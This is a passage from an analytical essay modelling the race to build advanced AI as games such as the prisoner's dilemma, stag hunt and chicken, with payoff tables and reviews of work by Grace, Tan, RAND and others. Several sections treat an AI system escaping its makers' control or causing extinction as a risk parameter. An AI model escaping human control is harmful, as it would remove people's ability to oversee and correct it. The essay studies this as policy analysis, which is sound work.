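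The students couldn't talk, sign contracts or inspect each other's plans, so the experiments leave out most of what very intelligent actors might use to change the game, as well as new ways of cheating. The players also had equal power. If knowing about a modest difference in test scores reduced trust between students, a much larger difference in ability might reduce it more, particularly if the stronger side could get what it wanted without its partner's help.

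A further problem is that nobody knows whether the language models want the points they are playing for. If they don't, they may not be in a prisoner's dilemma. A model that gives away its tokens may be making a real sacrifice, or it may be writing what its training has taught it a decent person would do. Its choice is therefore weak evidence of what a more capable system would do if it had its own goals and something to lose.

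## When does a shared risk of extinction remove the incentive to defect?

No player in those experiments risked death by defecting. If defecting could kill the defector, the incentive to defect may disappear, and several writers on AI have argued that it does. Their argument assumes a shared risk model. Under that assumption, we can work out how much the danger changes what a self-interested player should do.

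### A technology that kills its maker

An early version of the argument appears in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, an interview from August 2019. Shah, then a PhD student at Berkeley working on AI safety, doubted that competition would push developers to build more powerful systems despite safety failures. He contrasted AI with the nuclear standoff, to which people compare it. A nuclear threat works by hurting the other side, he said, whereas with AI, "if the destruction happens, that affects you too".

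A nuclear war would destroy the attacker because its victim would retaliate. Firing a missile does not in itself harm the country that fires it, so a country with the only bomb could use it safely. That gave every great power a reason to want the bomb first. An AI system that escaped its makers' control would kill them even if nobody retaliated, so building it first would not protect them.

Even if the United States and China both believed that the first to finish would win everything, Shah expected them to take far fewer risks because extinction would still be worse, though this case worried him a bit. He also doubted that the race has a finish line, since a lead in AI would probably shift the balance of power little by little. He guessed that there was roughly a 90% chance that AI systems would not wipe out humanity by working against it, even without extra effort from people worried about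 the long-term future, mainly because he expected AI to improve gradually enough for people to correct its faults.

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) gives the extreme case of the whole world coordinating on not eating sand. This needs no treaty, because hardly anyone gains by eating sand and people only have to know this. She puts an AI system that would harm its creators much more than it benefited them in the same class. Somebody might build one by mistake, but there would be no economic incentive to do so. She allows that decision-makers might be stubbornly wrong about the danger, or might gain from building the system if the harm came late enough.

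In a 2023 article for TIME, Grace explained how the AI race differs from an ordinary arms race. A country that builds weapons faster than its enemy can hope to win, but the winner of the AI race may be the AI. She compares the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach the riches by stepping carefully, but one person thinks that Bob might sprint and that he could sprint more carefully than Bob. That person has two motives for sprinting, the riches and his fear of what Bob will do, and the danger may weaken one much more than the other.

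People may also race when racing isn't in their interest. In her essay on the Trojan horse, Grace imagines cities dragging wooden horses through their gates, each trying to do so before its enemies. A city that sees its neighbours doing this still doesn't know whether its own horse contains treasure or soldiers. She thinks it matters whether racing is in the racers' interest, because people use the race to justify imposing great risks on others and giving up on any agreement. Both justifications require that it is.

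### The crossover risk

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses a simple model to work out how dangerous the project must be before racing is no longer worthwhile. Its author, the philosophy teacher, posts on LessWrong as Ikaxas and had promised the essay there in *Non-exhaustive list of posts I want to write at some point*. A reader of that list suggested that people who call the race a prisoner's dilemma may only mean that your best move depends on what others do. That is true of a stag hunt or chicken, but not of a prisoner's dilemma.

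The essay is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, a critic of the AI safety movement. Ash argues that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but that building a superintelligence and using it are the same act. A country that holds back therefore has nothing to retaliate with if its rival succeeds. He concludes that restraint makes sense only if the probability of catastrophe is well above 50%.

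In the essay's model, two rivals each choose to hold back or race. If both hold back, nothing changes and each gets 0. If either races, the first project to finish determines what happens to everyone. With probability p, it causes a catastrophe and each side loses d. Otherwise, the winner gets W and the loser gets a negative payoff L. If both race, each is equally likely to finish first. The model assumes that p is the same whether one side races or both do, which matters a lot later.

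The four payoffs are then:

- T = (1 − p)W − pd, for racing against a rival who holds back
- R = 0, for mutual restraint
- P = (1 − p)(W + L)/2 − pd, when both race
- S = (1 − p)L − pd, for holding back while the rival races

The exploitative motive to defect exists if T exceeds R, which here means that (1 − p)W is greater than pd. Moving the terms in p to one side gives W > p(W + d), or

p < W/(W + d).

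The right-hand side is the crossover risk. When the risk is higher than this, a player who is sure its rival will hold back does better to hold back too.

The protective motive exists if P exceeds S. The catastrophe term is the same in both and cancels out, which leaves

P − S = (1 − p)(W − L)/2.

This is positive whenever p is below 1, because winning is better than losing. If the rival is going to race anyway, staying out makes no one safer in this model and gives up the chance of winning.

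Suppose winning has a payoff of 1, losing has a payoff of −1, and a catastrophe has a payoff of −9. The crossover risk is then 10%. At a risk of 5%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

| Risk of 5% | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −1.40, 0.50 |
| A races | 0.50, −1.40 | −0.45, −0.45 |

At a risk of 30%, it is a stag hunt.

| Risk of 30% | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
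| A holds back | 0, 0 | −3.40, −2.00 |
| A races | −2.00, −3.40 | −2.70, −2.70 |

In the first table, A gains 0.50 by racing when B shows restraint. In the second, A loses 2.00 by doing so, but if B races, A still does better by racing (−2.70) than by showing restraint (−3.40). This protective motive disappears only at p = 1, when every outcome except mutual restraint is worth −9 to both players, as in the "Doomsday" game.

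Ash's figure of 50% is therefore right only if a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good. If it is 9 times as bad, the crossover is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1%. Real decision-makers may not see it as that much worse. The disagreement over what to call the race may also be smaller than it looks, because the title of Abraham and colleagues' RAND report would fit the first table and the label "trust dilemma" would fit the second.

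### Why the fear of losing doesn't move the crossover

Ash is mostly worried about L, the loss to a country if its rival builds the system in secret and it works. He says that country would have lost, with no way to respond. But L doesn't appear in the formula for the crossover, so a larger loss doesn't change how dangerous the project would have to be before a country gave it up, although it seems natural that it would.

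The crossover depends only on T and R, the payoffs from racing and from holding back when the rival holds back. A player whose rival isn't racing can't lose the race, so it chooses between the status quo and a gamble on W or d. L matters only when the rival races, so it affects P and S but not T or R. The probability of finishing first when both race doesn't affect T or R either. The crossover in the example would therefore be 10% whether losing meant a minor embarrassment or permanent subjugation.

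When the risk is low, these two quantities can also make a player prefer a race to mutual restraint. If A has an 80% chance of winning when both race, it prefers a race at any risk below about 6%. If the loser loses half as much as the winner gains, both players prefer a race at risks below about 3%. Game theorists call this *deadlock*. It isn't a prisoner's dilemma, because at least one player doesn't want the agreement even if everyone would keep it.

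Making a project safer can make restraint harder to sustain. When the risk is 30%, two rivals who trust each other can both hold back and each get 0. If their engineers cut the risk to 9%, a rival who races while the other holds back gets 0.10, and the prisoner's dilemma returns. If both race, each gets −0.81. The shared danger therefore deters the most reckless projects but leaves a selfish reason to run a 9% risk of killing everyone, which is consistent with Shah's prediction that risky behaviour would be reduced but not eliminated.

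### How much trust is still necessary

Above the crossover, holding back is a good idea only for a player who is sufficiently confident that its rival will do the same. Let x be the probability that A gives to B's holding back. A expects (1 − x)S from holding back and xT + (1 − x)P from racing. Holding back is better if

x > (P − S)/((P − S) + (R − T)).

The numerator is what a player loses by holding back against a racer, and R − T is what it loses by racing against someone who holds back. When losing is as bad as winning is good, so that L = −W, the condition simplifies to

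x > (1 − p)W/(pd).

The table below gives the confidence that a player needs, with W = 1 and d = 9.

| Risk of catastrophe | L = −1 | L = −3 | L = −9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 81% | 90% | 96% |
| 20% | 44% | 62% | 80% |
| 30% | 26% | 41% | 64% |
| 50% | 11% | 20% | 38% |

Ash's worry matters here because the worse it is to come second, the more confident a player must be that its rival will hold back. At a 30% risk of extinction, a player who would lose only 1 by coming second can hold back on fairly weak evidence of its rival's restraint. It needs 41% confidence if it would lose 3, and 64% if coming second would be as bad as extinction. Fear of losing can therefore make racing the sensible choice for a player who distrusts its rival, though it can't turn this stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma.

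The first row also counts against the more optimistic passages in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. The essay says that if catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good, a risk of only 10% makes an agreement feasible. But at exactly 10%, a player would race unless it were certain that its rival would hold back. At 12%, it would need to be 81% sure. A player with no idea what its rival will do, who therefore assumes a 50% chance that it holds back, would hold back only if the risk were above about 18%. The essay does acknowledge that verification and assurance are the hard part, even though neither side would have a reason to break an agreement it trusted the other to keep.

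Unequal rivals need different amounts of confidence that the other will hold back. At a risk of 30%, with L back at −1, a player with an 80% chance of winning the race needs to be 36% sure, while its weaker rival needs to be only 12% sure. The stronger player has more to lose by staying out of a race that happens anyway, so it may need more reassurance.

### States that care only about survival

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) also conclude that the race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, but they use a different argument. They borrow two assumptions from people who want the United States to race, namely that superintelligence would be militarily decisive and that rational states put survival first. They argue that anyone who accepts these assumptions should expect a race to be extremely dangerous.

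One danger is war. A system that could overcome a nuclear-armed country's ability to retaliate would threaten that country's existence, so the country might attack the data centres before the system was finished. The racing state could avoid this only if its rivals didn't understand what it was building, didn't know about the project, or thought they might win. The last of these requires a close race, which would use up the time for safety work that a comfortable lead is supposed to provide. The lead also disappears if rivals can steal the research, but if they can't, they have more reason to attack.

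A system strong enough to defeat every army would also be a disaster if it escaped control. Its abilities would probably have to grow very fast to give one country a decisive lead, and Katzke and Futerman expect control to be hardest during such rapid growth. Even a system that stayed under control would give enormous power to the few people in charge of it, who might then overthrow the democracy they had built it to defend. This last danger might not deter leaders who expected to be among those few. If each of the three dangers had an independent 10% chance of happening, the state would have only about a 73% chance of avoiding them all.

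Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma as long as the dangers are not negligible. In the model above, this conclusion depends heavily on their assumption about survival. For a state that wants only to survive, winning is worth no more than mutual restraint, so W and the crossover are both 0, and any risk removes the motive to exploit. A state that also wants to dominate has a positive W, and at a risk of 5% it could still be in the prisoner's dilemma shown earlier. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely the loss of control is, so their argument can't rule this out.

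The same assumption about survival makes the protective motive stronger, because it implies that being at an enemy's mercy is no better than extinction. In the paper's example, the United States is about to complete a superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which would lead to extinction or Chinese domination. The United States considers these outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead, because 10% is less than 20%. Even though it has no wish to dominate anyone, it would stop only if it were more than 90% sure that China wouldn't build one.

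### Can the rivals trust each other enough?

Katzke and Futerman are optimistic that states could reach the necessary level of trust. They illustrate the race with a game whose payoffs are R = 10, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. (Their table gives these values only if the column player's payoff comes first in the two mixed cells. Under the usual convention, it would show a game of harmony.) With these payoffs, a state needs to be only about 11% sure that its rival will cooperate for cooperation to be the better choice. They argue more generally that the necessary confidence falls as the gap between the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection widens, and that this gap is very wide for superintelligence.

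A wider gap between the payoffs from mutual restraint and a mutual race doesn't always make trust easier. In the model with a 30% risk, changing L, the payoff from losing the race, from −1 to −3 widens the gap by lowering the payoff from a mutual race from −2.70 to −3.40. Yet the confidence a player needs that its rival will hold back rises from 26% to 41%. That threshold depends on how much a player loses by trusting a rival who races, compared with how much it loses by racing against a rival who would have held back. A worse catastrophe and a worse defeat both lower the payoff from a mutual race, but the first makes trust easier and the second makes it harder.

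They also suggest that two states could trust each other by showing that they were reliably rational, since a rational state would have no reason to break the agreement. But a rational state does have a reason if it expects the other to break it. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria of a stag hunt, so each side can know that the other is rational without knowing which one it expects. Hofstadter described the same reverberant doubt in the game with the buttons.

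Verification is a better basis for trust, and it doesn't have to be perfect. In the American example, suppose the 20% is the chance that China already has a secret project. If American monitoring would detect such a project 60% of the time and never raise a false alarm, finding nothing would raise American confidence that there is no such project from 80% to about 91%. That is just enough for the United States to stop, even though the payoffs haven't changed.

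Monitoring can remove the incentive to defect, even in a prisoner's dilemma, if B would see A's project early enough to start its own and is able to catch up. A could then no longer expect to race alone. In the 5% table, its choice would be between 0 for mutual restraint and −0.45 for a mutual race, so it would do better to hold back.

States often reject monitoring that they could carry out. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose research Katzke and Futerman discuss, argue that arms control is rare mainly because inspections open enough to prove compliance can also expose military secrets. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that the problem is worst when a technology's military uses are hard to distinguish from its civilian ones and when it is used throughout the economy and the armed forces. Both are true of AI in general. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easier to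 monitor, because it would need enormous data centres that other countries could observe from outside without learning anything new about each other's armies. They accept that this would change if developers could spread the work over many smaller sites or find methods that needed much less computing power.

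## Why might rivals who agree on the risk still race?

The model in the previous section assumed that a catastrophe is equally likely whether one side races or both do, so an actor that expects its rival to race can join in without making anyone less safe. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) consider a similar objection to their own view, that a rival who is racing anyway creates most of the danger by itself, so joining in makes a catastrophe only slightly more likely and defeat much less likely. The strength of this reason depends on the added risk, meaning how much one actor's racing raises the probability of catastrophe, given what the others do.

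### The danger that one more racer adds

Let p₁ be the probability of catastrophe if one side races, and p₂ the probability if both do. Winning is worth 1, losing −1 and a catastrophe −9, as before. An actor that stays out while its rival races loses 1 if the rival's project works and 9 if it doesn't, so it expects −1 − 8p₁. If it joins in, it is as likely to win as to lose, so those two payoffs cancel out and it expects −9p₂. Joining is better if

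p₂ < (1 + 8p₁)/9.

When one racer creates a 5% risk, a second is better off joining as long as the total risk stays below about 15.6%. When one racer creates a 20% risk, the limit is about 28.9%. The crossover risk is still 10%, but it now applies to p₁, because an actor that races against a restrained rival races alone. These two tests can produce four different games, and mutual restraint is worth 0 in all of them.

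| p₁ | p₂ | Racing alone (T) | Both racing (P) | Holding back alone (S) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 0.50 | −0.54 | −1.40 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 5% | 20% | 0.50 | −1.80 | −1.40 | Chicken |
| 20% | 22% | −1.00 | −1.98 | −2.60 | Stag hunt |
| 20% | 35% | −1.00 | −3.15 | −2.60 | Harmony |

In the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, the second racer adds only 1 or 2 percentage points of risk, so the best reply to a racing rival is to race. In chicken and harmony, the second racer adds 15 points, so an actor does better to stay out and hope that its rival's project works, even though the actor will probably lose.

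The risk a second racer adds depends on which projects can cause a catastrophe. If only the first finished project can, and both sides are equally careless, a second racer may add almost nothing. But if either project could kill everyone during testing, a second racer adds another chance of disaster. Suppose each project has an independent probability r of causing a catastrophe. Joining a rival's race is then worthwhile only if r is below 1/9, or about 11%. Starting a race alone is worthwhile only if r is below the 10% crossover, so the game is a stag hunt only between 10% and 11%. Below that range it is a prisoner's dilemma, and above it the game is harmony, in which neither side needs to trust the other.

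Chicken is the only one of the four games in which a side can gain by threatening to race. If A convinces B that it will race whatever happens, B does better by holding back (−1.40) than by racing (−1.80), and A gets 0.50. As in bargaining, this can start a commitment race, in which each side tries to make its project impossible to cancel before the other does. If both succeed, they are committed to a 20% risk of extinction. A promise to hold back works badly in chicken, because the rival will race if it believes the promise. In the stag hunt, the same promise would lead the rival to hold back, and a threat would only make it race too.

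### Races with many entrants

Each additional racer adds less risk than the one before, because a catastrophe that kills everyone can happen only once. If each laboratory's project has an independent 5% chance of causing one, the first laboratory adds 5 percentage points of risk, the tenth adds about 3, and the twentieth adds fewer than 2. When many laboratories are racing, each can therefore say, correctly, that withdrawing would do little to reduce the total risk.

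This doesn't always make joining worthwhile, because a crowded field also gives each entrant a smaller chance of winning. If all entrants are equally likely to win and the payoffs are as above, a fourth laboratory gains by joining three others, but a fifth does better to stay out. Those four create a total risk of about 18.5%, and all of them would have been better off if nobody had raced.

The result is worse if only the winner's project is dangerous and all the racers are equally careless, because a new entrant then adds no risk. A laboratory with a one-in-twenty chance of winning still does better to race, and so does every other laboratory that could enter.

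### When would two states both pause?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest, using a model in which the added risk is small but not zero. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. Dung is one of its authors, and two others work for the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it will be safe.

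Each of two states chooses either to race or to pause and make its project as safe as possible. A state that pauses is slower but can still finish first. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if a racing state finishes first and zero if a pausing state does. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe defeat is worth 0 when the winner takes everything.

Suppose two states, A and B, are equally capable and the model's measure of technological uncertainty is low, at 0.1. A state that races then beats one that pauses about 82% of the time. If B pauses, A's chance of winning safely is 50% if it also pauses and about 69% if it races, but racing also creates a 12% risk of catastrophe. If the harm from a catastrophe is more than about 1.6 times the value of winning, racing is worse for A than pausing, and mutual restraint is stable.

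If B races, A has about a 42% chance of a safe win by racing too, but only an 18% chance by pausing. Racing raises the risk of catastrophe only from about 12% to 15%, because B would probably win and create the danger even if A paused. For pausing to be A's better choice whatever B does, the loss from a catastrophe must therefore be more than about 8.9 times the value of the prize.

These multiples look low partly because they are measured from the payoff for a safe defeat. The states in this model also expect a mutual pause to end in a safe win for one of them, which makes a pause worth 0.5 to each. If gains and losses are measured from that value, as in the earlier tables, the loss from a catastrophe has to be about 4 times the winner's gain before mutual restraint is stable, and about 19 times before each state would pause whatever the other does.

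Roussel and colleagues call the possible situations "worlds". In *Preemption*, a race is the only stable outcome. In *Trust*, mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable, as in a stag hunt. In *Safe Harmony*, both states pause. In *Subversion*, the leading state pauses and the lagging one races, hoping to overtake it. The table shows which costs of catastrophe, as multiples of the prize, put the states in each world. Its values come from the paper's formulas, with the same risk and uncertainty as before.

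| Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Preemption | Subversion | Trust | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 1.6 | – | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| 73% | Below 2.8 | – | 2.8 to 4.3 | Above 4.3 |
| 88% | Below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6 | – | Above 3.6 |

A lead makes the stronger state more willing to pause, since it will probably win anyway, and makes the weaker state less willing. A moderate lead therefore makes restraint harder at first, because the weaker state must fear a catastrophe more before it will stop. But the lead also reduces the need for trust. When a catastrophe would be 5 times as bad as winning would be good, two equal states could still race because they distrust each other. If one of them has a 73% chance of winning, it pauses whatever its rival does, and the rival then does best to pause too.

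Restraint also becomes easier when winning matters less. If a safe loser keeps 30% of the prize, the two thresholds for equal states fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling the uncertainty about what it would take to build the technology reduces them to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners becomes a less reliable way to win.

The 15% figure is a rough estimate. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys, including one of more than 2,700 researchers in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes. In the model, a higher risk also means that a racing state moves faster. If racing carries a 30% risk, mutual restraint is stable once the loss from a catastrophe is about 0.6 times the value of the prize. But a state would hold back against a racing rival only if the loss were about 21 times the prize, because the rival is so fast that it will almost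 certainly create the danger by itself. A more dangerous shortcut can therefore make restraint more attractive to states that trust each other but less attractive to states that don't.

### A catastrophe that cancels out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is much more pessimistic and concludes that no catastrophe is bad enough to deter the race. To illustrate his argument, suppose a working system is worth 100 to the first side to deploy it and nothing to the other. Deploying it costs 10, and there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe in which each side would lose 900.

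A side that deploys first expects 80 from the prize, minus 180 for the danger of catastrophe and 10 for the cost, for a total of −110. A side that lets its rival deploy first expects −180, because the catastrophe would hit it just as hard. Deploying first is better by 70. If the catastrophe caused a loss of 9,000 instead, the expected loss would be 1,800 and the two payoffs would be −1,730 and −1,800, so deploying first would still be better by 70. Tan calls this the cancellation effect, because the size of the catastrophe doesn't change the difference between the payoffs.

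Tan calls the range of prizes for which rational rivals deploy, even though they expect to lose by it, the "suicide region". In this example, it runs from 12.5 to 237.5. Making the catastrophe ten times worse raises the upper limit to about 2,260 and leaves the lower limit unchanged, so Tan concludes that greater danger widens the region. It widens because more deployments now have a negative expected value. The rivals still deploy for the same prizes as before, so the greater danger doesn't give them a new reason to race.

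Like Rohin Shah, Tan contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, but he draws the opposite conclusion. He points out that a country can avoid a nuclear war by not starting one, as long as its rival is also deterred, so the horror of the war gives it a reason to wait. But waiting doesn't protect anyone from a catastrophe that a rival's AI system causes.

But Tan's comparison leaves out the possibility that nobody deploys, which is worth 0 in the example. A side that expects its rival to hold back would get 0 by also holding back and −110 by deploying. The cancellation effect is the protective motive from the stag hunt, where the catastrophe also dropped out of the comparison between P and S. It gives each side a reason not to stop alone, but it doesn't show that they couldn't stop together. Tan partly accepts this, saying that his model applies to a race already under way, in which nobody can deter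 the rival from accelerating.

A better argument for Tan's conclusion is that rivals look ahead. Suppose the prize is growing slowly, and both sides can see that it will pass 237.5 next year. From then on, deploying will be worthwhile even against a patient rival, so both will try to deploy, and whoever comes second will expect −180. Deploying first the day before brings only a tiny loss, so each side would rather move then. By backward induction, the same reasoning applies to each earlier day, back to when the prize is worth only 12.5. An agreement to wait until the technology is worth the risk could therefore collapse long before it is. To avoid this, the rivals would also have to settle in advance who may deploy at that point, or how they will share the gains.

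Tan proposes two remedies. One is a penalty that only the first mover would pay, so it wouldn't cancel out. A developer would put up money before deploying and forfeit the money if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. To remove the suicide region completely, the penalty would have to be twice what the catastrophe costs each side, and Tan admits nobody could afford this when the catastrophe is global ruin. He thinks smaller penalties would still help.

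The other remedy is to share the prize. In the example, the rivals would wait as long as is best for them jointly only if the follower received about 49% of it. But someone would have to make the winner share, and a side that had just gained overwhelming power could refuse. This is the commitment problem that Powell describes between rising and declining states.

A worse catastrophe can even encourage racing if one side thinks it is more careful than the other. Suppose A puts its own risk at 10% and B's at 20%. A expects −10 from deploying first and −180 from following, so the advantage of going first is now 170, and it grows as the catastrophe gets worse. Tan calls this extra motive a "saviour premium". A believes that its entry would make a catastrophe less likely. A may be right, but two rivals who share a risk model can't both race for this reason, because at most one of them can be the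 more careful.

### Why the models disagree

In their RAND report, Abraham and colleagues model two countries that can each take a careful approach or accelerate. They assume that exactly one country will develop artificial general intelligence, whatever the two do. Suppose coming first is worth 100 and coming second 20, and that a careful country has only a 20% chance of beating one that accelerates. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of coming first. Accelerating then raises a country's chance from 50% to 80% against a careful rival, or from 20% to 50% against an accelerating one. Either way the chance rises by 30 percentage points, and since coming first is worth 80 more than coming second, the expected gain is 24.

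If either country accelerates, the extra danger harms both. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when this harm is below 24 and a stag hunt when it is above 24. According to Abraham and colleagues, it can't be chicken under realistic conditions, but this is because their model assumes the harm stays the same when a second country accelerates, which they list as a limitation. If each country instead suffered a harm of 10 when one accelerated and 40 when both did, a country would gain by accelerating alone, since the benefit of 24 exceeds the harm of 10. It would lose by joining a rival, since the additional harm of 30 exceeds the benefit. The game would then be chicken, even with nothing unusual about either country.

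Tan's result also depends on the assumption that joining a race adds no risk, which makes the size of the catastrophe irrelevant to the decision. Even a small added risk makes it relevant. Suppose one racer creates a 5% risk of catastrophe and a second would raise it to 6%. If the second has as much to lose from defeat as it could gain from victory, it does better to stay out once a catastrophe is more than 95 times as bad as winning is good. Someone who thinks extinction is a thousand times as bad should stay out even if joining would add only a tenth of a percentage point to the risk.

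The comparison therefore depends on how bad a catastrophe can be in the model. Roussel and colleagues say that the 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, which began this literature, capped the loss from a catastrophe at the gain from winning. Under that cap, the two equal states described above would be certain to race if the winner took everything, because mutual restraint became stable only when the loss reached 1.6 times the prize.

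Even an unlimited catastrophe may not deter someone who thinks losing would be just as bad. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind a rival. The warning compares this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". An official who thinks this way gets the worst possible payoff by staying out, whether or not the rival's project works, so no added risk could make staying out the better choice. The chicken and harmony games in the first table arise only if losing is much less bad than extinction.

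The remaining disagreement is about timing. Abraham and colleagues mostly consider countries that choose a strategy at the start, while Tan considers rivals who are about to deploy. Another version of the RAND model connects the two by dividing development into rounds, any of which may bring the decisive breakthrough. Suppose accelerating is worth 14 more than being careful if the breakthrough comes in the current round. If the chance of a breakthrough that round is 10%, careful development is stable as long as its ordinary benefits per round exceed those of accelerating by about 1.6. If the chance is 50%, they have to exceed them by 14. Two countries could therefore be right to trust each other for years and still have good reason to worry as the breakthrough approaches.

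### How much would the winner win?

People who favour racing often assume that the first country to build artificial general intelligence would gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning enough power to dominate the world. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt this. Very advanced AI might defeat an opponent that had only today's systems, but a real rival would probably be only slightly behind. If a country needs a lead of fifteen steps to dominate its rivals, reaching any particular step first won't be enough.

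They also think a long lead would be hard to keep, partly because, as Katzke and Futerman argued, rivals could steal the research or attack the data centres, and systems that improved fast enough to create a long lead would be harder to control. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level scale of security, where level five would stop the most determined state attackers.

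None of this is conclusive, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept, and AI might also make theft and sabotage easier to prevent. Their conclusion about the game also needs another step. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which a player gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if both sides hold back, 2 if both race, and 0 for holding back alone. They lower the payoff for a mutual race to 1 because it is so dangerous, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because winning is worth less than people think. They say that racing is then no longer dominant. But against a rival who holds back, racing and restraint both yield 3, and against a rival who races, racing yields 1 and restraint 0, so a cautious player would have no reason to stop.

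By their own argument, losing should be less terrible if the winner can't dominate the loser, so S should rise too. If S rose above 1, holding back would be the better reply to a racing rival. A smaller winner's advantage therefore weakens both motives to race, which agrees with the results of Roussel and colleagues.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a country should race against a rival that is certain to race, because they think no such rival exists. In 2025 they saw little sign of a real race to artificial general intelligence. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and anyone could download many of the leading models. Rendall and colleagues wrote in 2026 that China still did not appear to be racing to superintelligence, though it might start if it came to believe that the United States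 was. If they are right, the United States should be comparing its payoff from racing while China holds back (T) with its payoff if both hold back (R), and the argument that a rival will create the danger anyway doesn't yet apply.

One side's choice can also change the other's. In a stag hunt, a country that races because it thinks a race is inevitable may cause the race it expected. Visible restraint could prevent this, though it would not prevent a race in a prisoner's dilemma.

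### The danger of knowing who is ahead

When rivals monitor each other for reassurance that both are showing restraint, they may also learn who is winning. Roussel and colleagues report that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that knowing too much about a rival's progress can lead competitors to neglect safety, making a catastrophe more likely. Abraham and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager for the related point that changing what rivals know can promote cooperation.

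The model of Roussel and colleagues can illustrate why. In the earlier case, the leader has a 73% chance of winning if both sides make the same choice. A weaker state that knows it is behind expects only a 27% chance of winning after a mutual pause. By racing while the leader pauses, it could raise its chance of a safe win to about 53%. It is willing to pause only if the harm from a catastrophe is at least 2.8 times the value of winning.

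If neither state knows which of them is ahead, each sees a 50% chance of winning after a mutual pause and about a 66% chance of a safe win if it races alone. Racing then offers a much smaller improvement, and both are willing to pause once the loss from a catastrophe is about 1.4 times the value of the prize. So if the loss is twice the value of the prize, the two states could keep to a mutual pause until they learned who was ahead, when it would fail. Roussel and colleagues didn't include this kind of uncertainty in their model, but they expected it to make a moratorium easier to sustain.

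Tan thinks the effect of monitoring would change over time. While neither side is close to deploying, reliable inspections can reassure both that they have time to be careful. Near the end of the race, the same inspections might show a lagging country that its rival is about to finish, and it might then deploy an unsafe system of its own in desperation. He therefore recommends combining inspections with an agreement to share the prize, so that the lagging country has less to fear.

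Keeping rivals ignorant of each other's progress makes a pause more attractive, but it could also make war more likely. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two countries may disagree about which is stronger, and both may think they would win a war. Ideally, an inspector would confirm that a project had stopped without revealing how far it had got. That may be difficult if inspectors rely on watching large data centres, since the size of a data centre is a clue to how powerful a system its owner could build.

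## Do actors take the risk because they are trapped, or because they value the outcomes differently?

Most of the examples so far gave both rivals the same payoffs, but real rivals can agree on every probability and still disagree about how good success or how bad a catastrophe would be. An actor that likes the gamble would race even without a rival. One test of whether an actor is trapped is whether it would sign an unbreakable agreement that stopped everyone, including itself. An actor that likes the gamble would refuse, so it has no use for the inspectors and enforceable treaties that can free a trapped one.

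### Who pays for an extinction?

Knowing that an AI system might cause extinction wouldn't reliably remove the incentive to use it, according to AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022). Most of the harm from extinction falls on other people, which economists call an *externality*, so someone who decides for private gain will take more risk than is good for everyone.

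This externality is very large. People value their own lives at about $10 million, judging by how much money they want in return for a slightly higher risk of death. Someone who valued her life at that and cared about nothing else would take a 10% risk of extinction for anything over $1 million. If she valued all eight billion lives equally, extinction would cost $80 quadrillion, and she should accept at most about a one-in-80-billion risk of it for $1 million. The $10 million figure comes from small risks, and most people would want far more than $1 million to face a one-in-ten chance of death. But a higher figure wouldn't narrow the gap, because counting everyone would still make the loss eight billion times larger.

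States count more lives than a selfish individual does, but only a fraction of the total. If a state counts only its own citizens, and they make up 5% of humanity, it would accept twenty times as much risk for the same benefit as it would if it counted everyone. If they make up 1%, it would accept a hundred times as much.

AI Impacts gives the example of a developer deciding whether to deploy the largest model yet, which she thinks has a 1% chance of being the one that endangers humanity. She values humanity's future highly, but less than ten times as much as her own career. Avoiding the risk is therefore worth less than a tenth of her career to her, and she would lose more than that by cancelling the project. No rival affects her decision, so she is willing rather than trapped. In another example, someone can hire an AI lawyer for $100 or a human one for $10,000. She believes that relying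 on such systems is gradually disempowering humanity, and she minds this, but her own contribution is too small to justify the extra expense. She might well vote to ban AI lawyers for everyone, in which case she is trapped.

The externality argument holds only if the person who takes the risk gets a larger share of the gains than of the losses. Suppose that a project has a 10% chance of killing everyone and would otherwise bring each person benefits worth $2 million. If people value their lives at $10 million, a purely selfish developer would go ahead, and everyone else would want her to. If she gets $2 million and everyone else gets $100,000 each, she would still go ahead, but the others would want her to stop.

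### The same risk with different stakes

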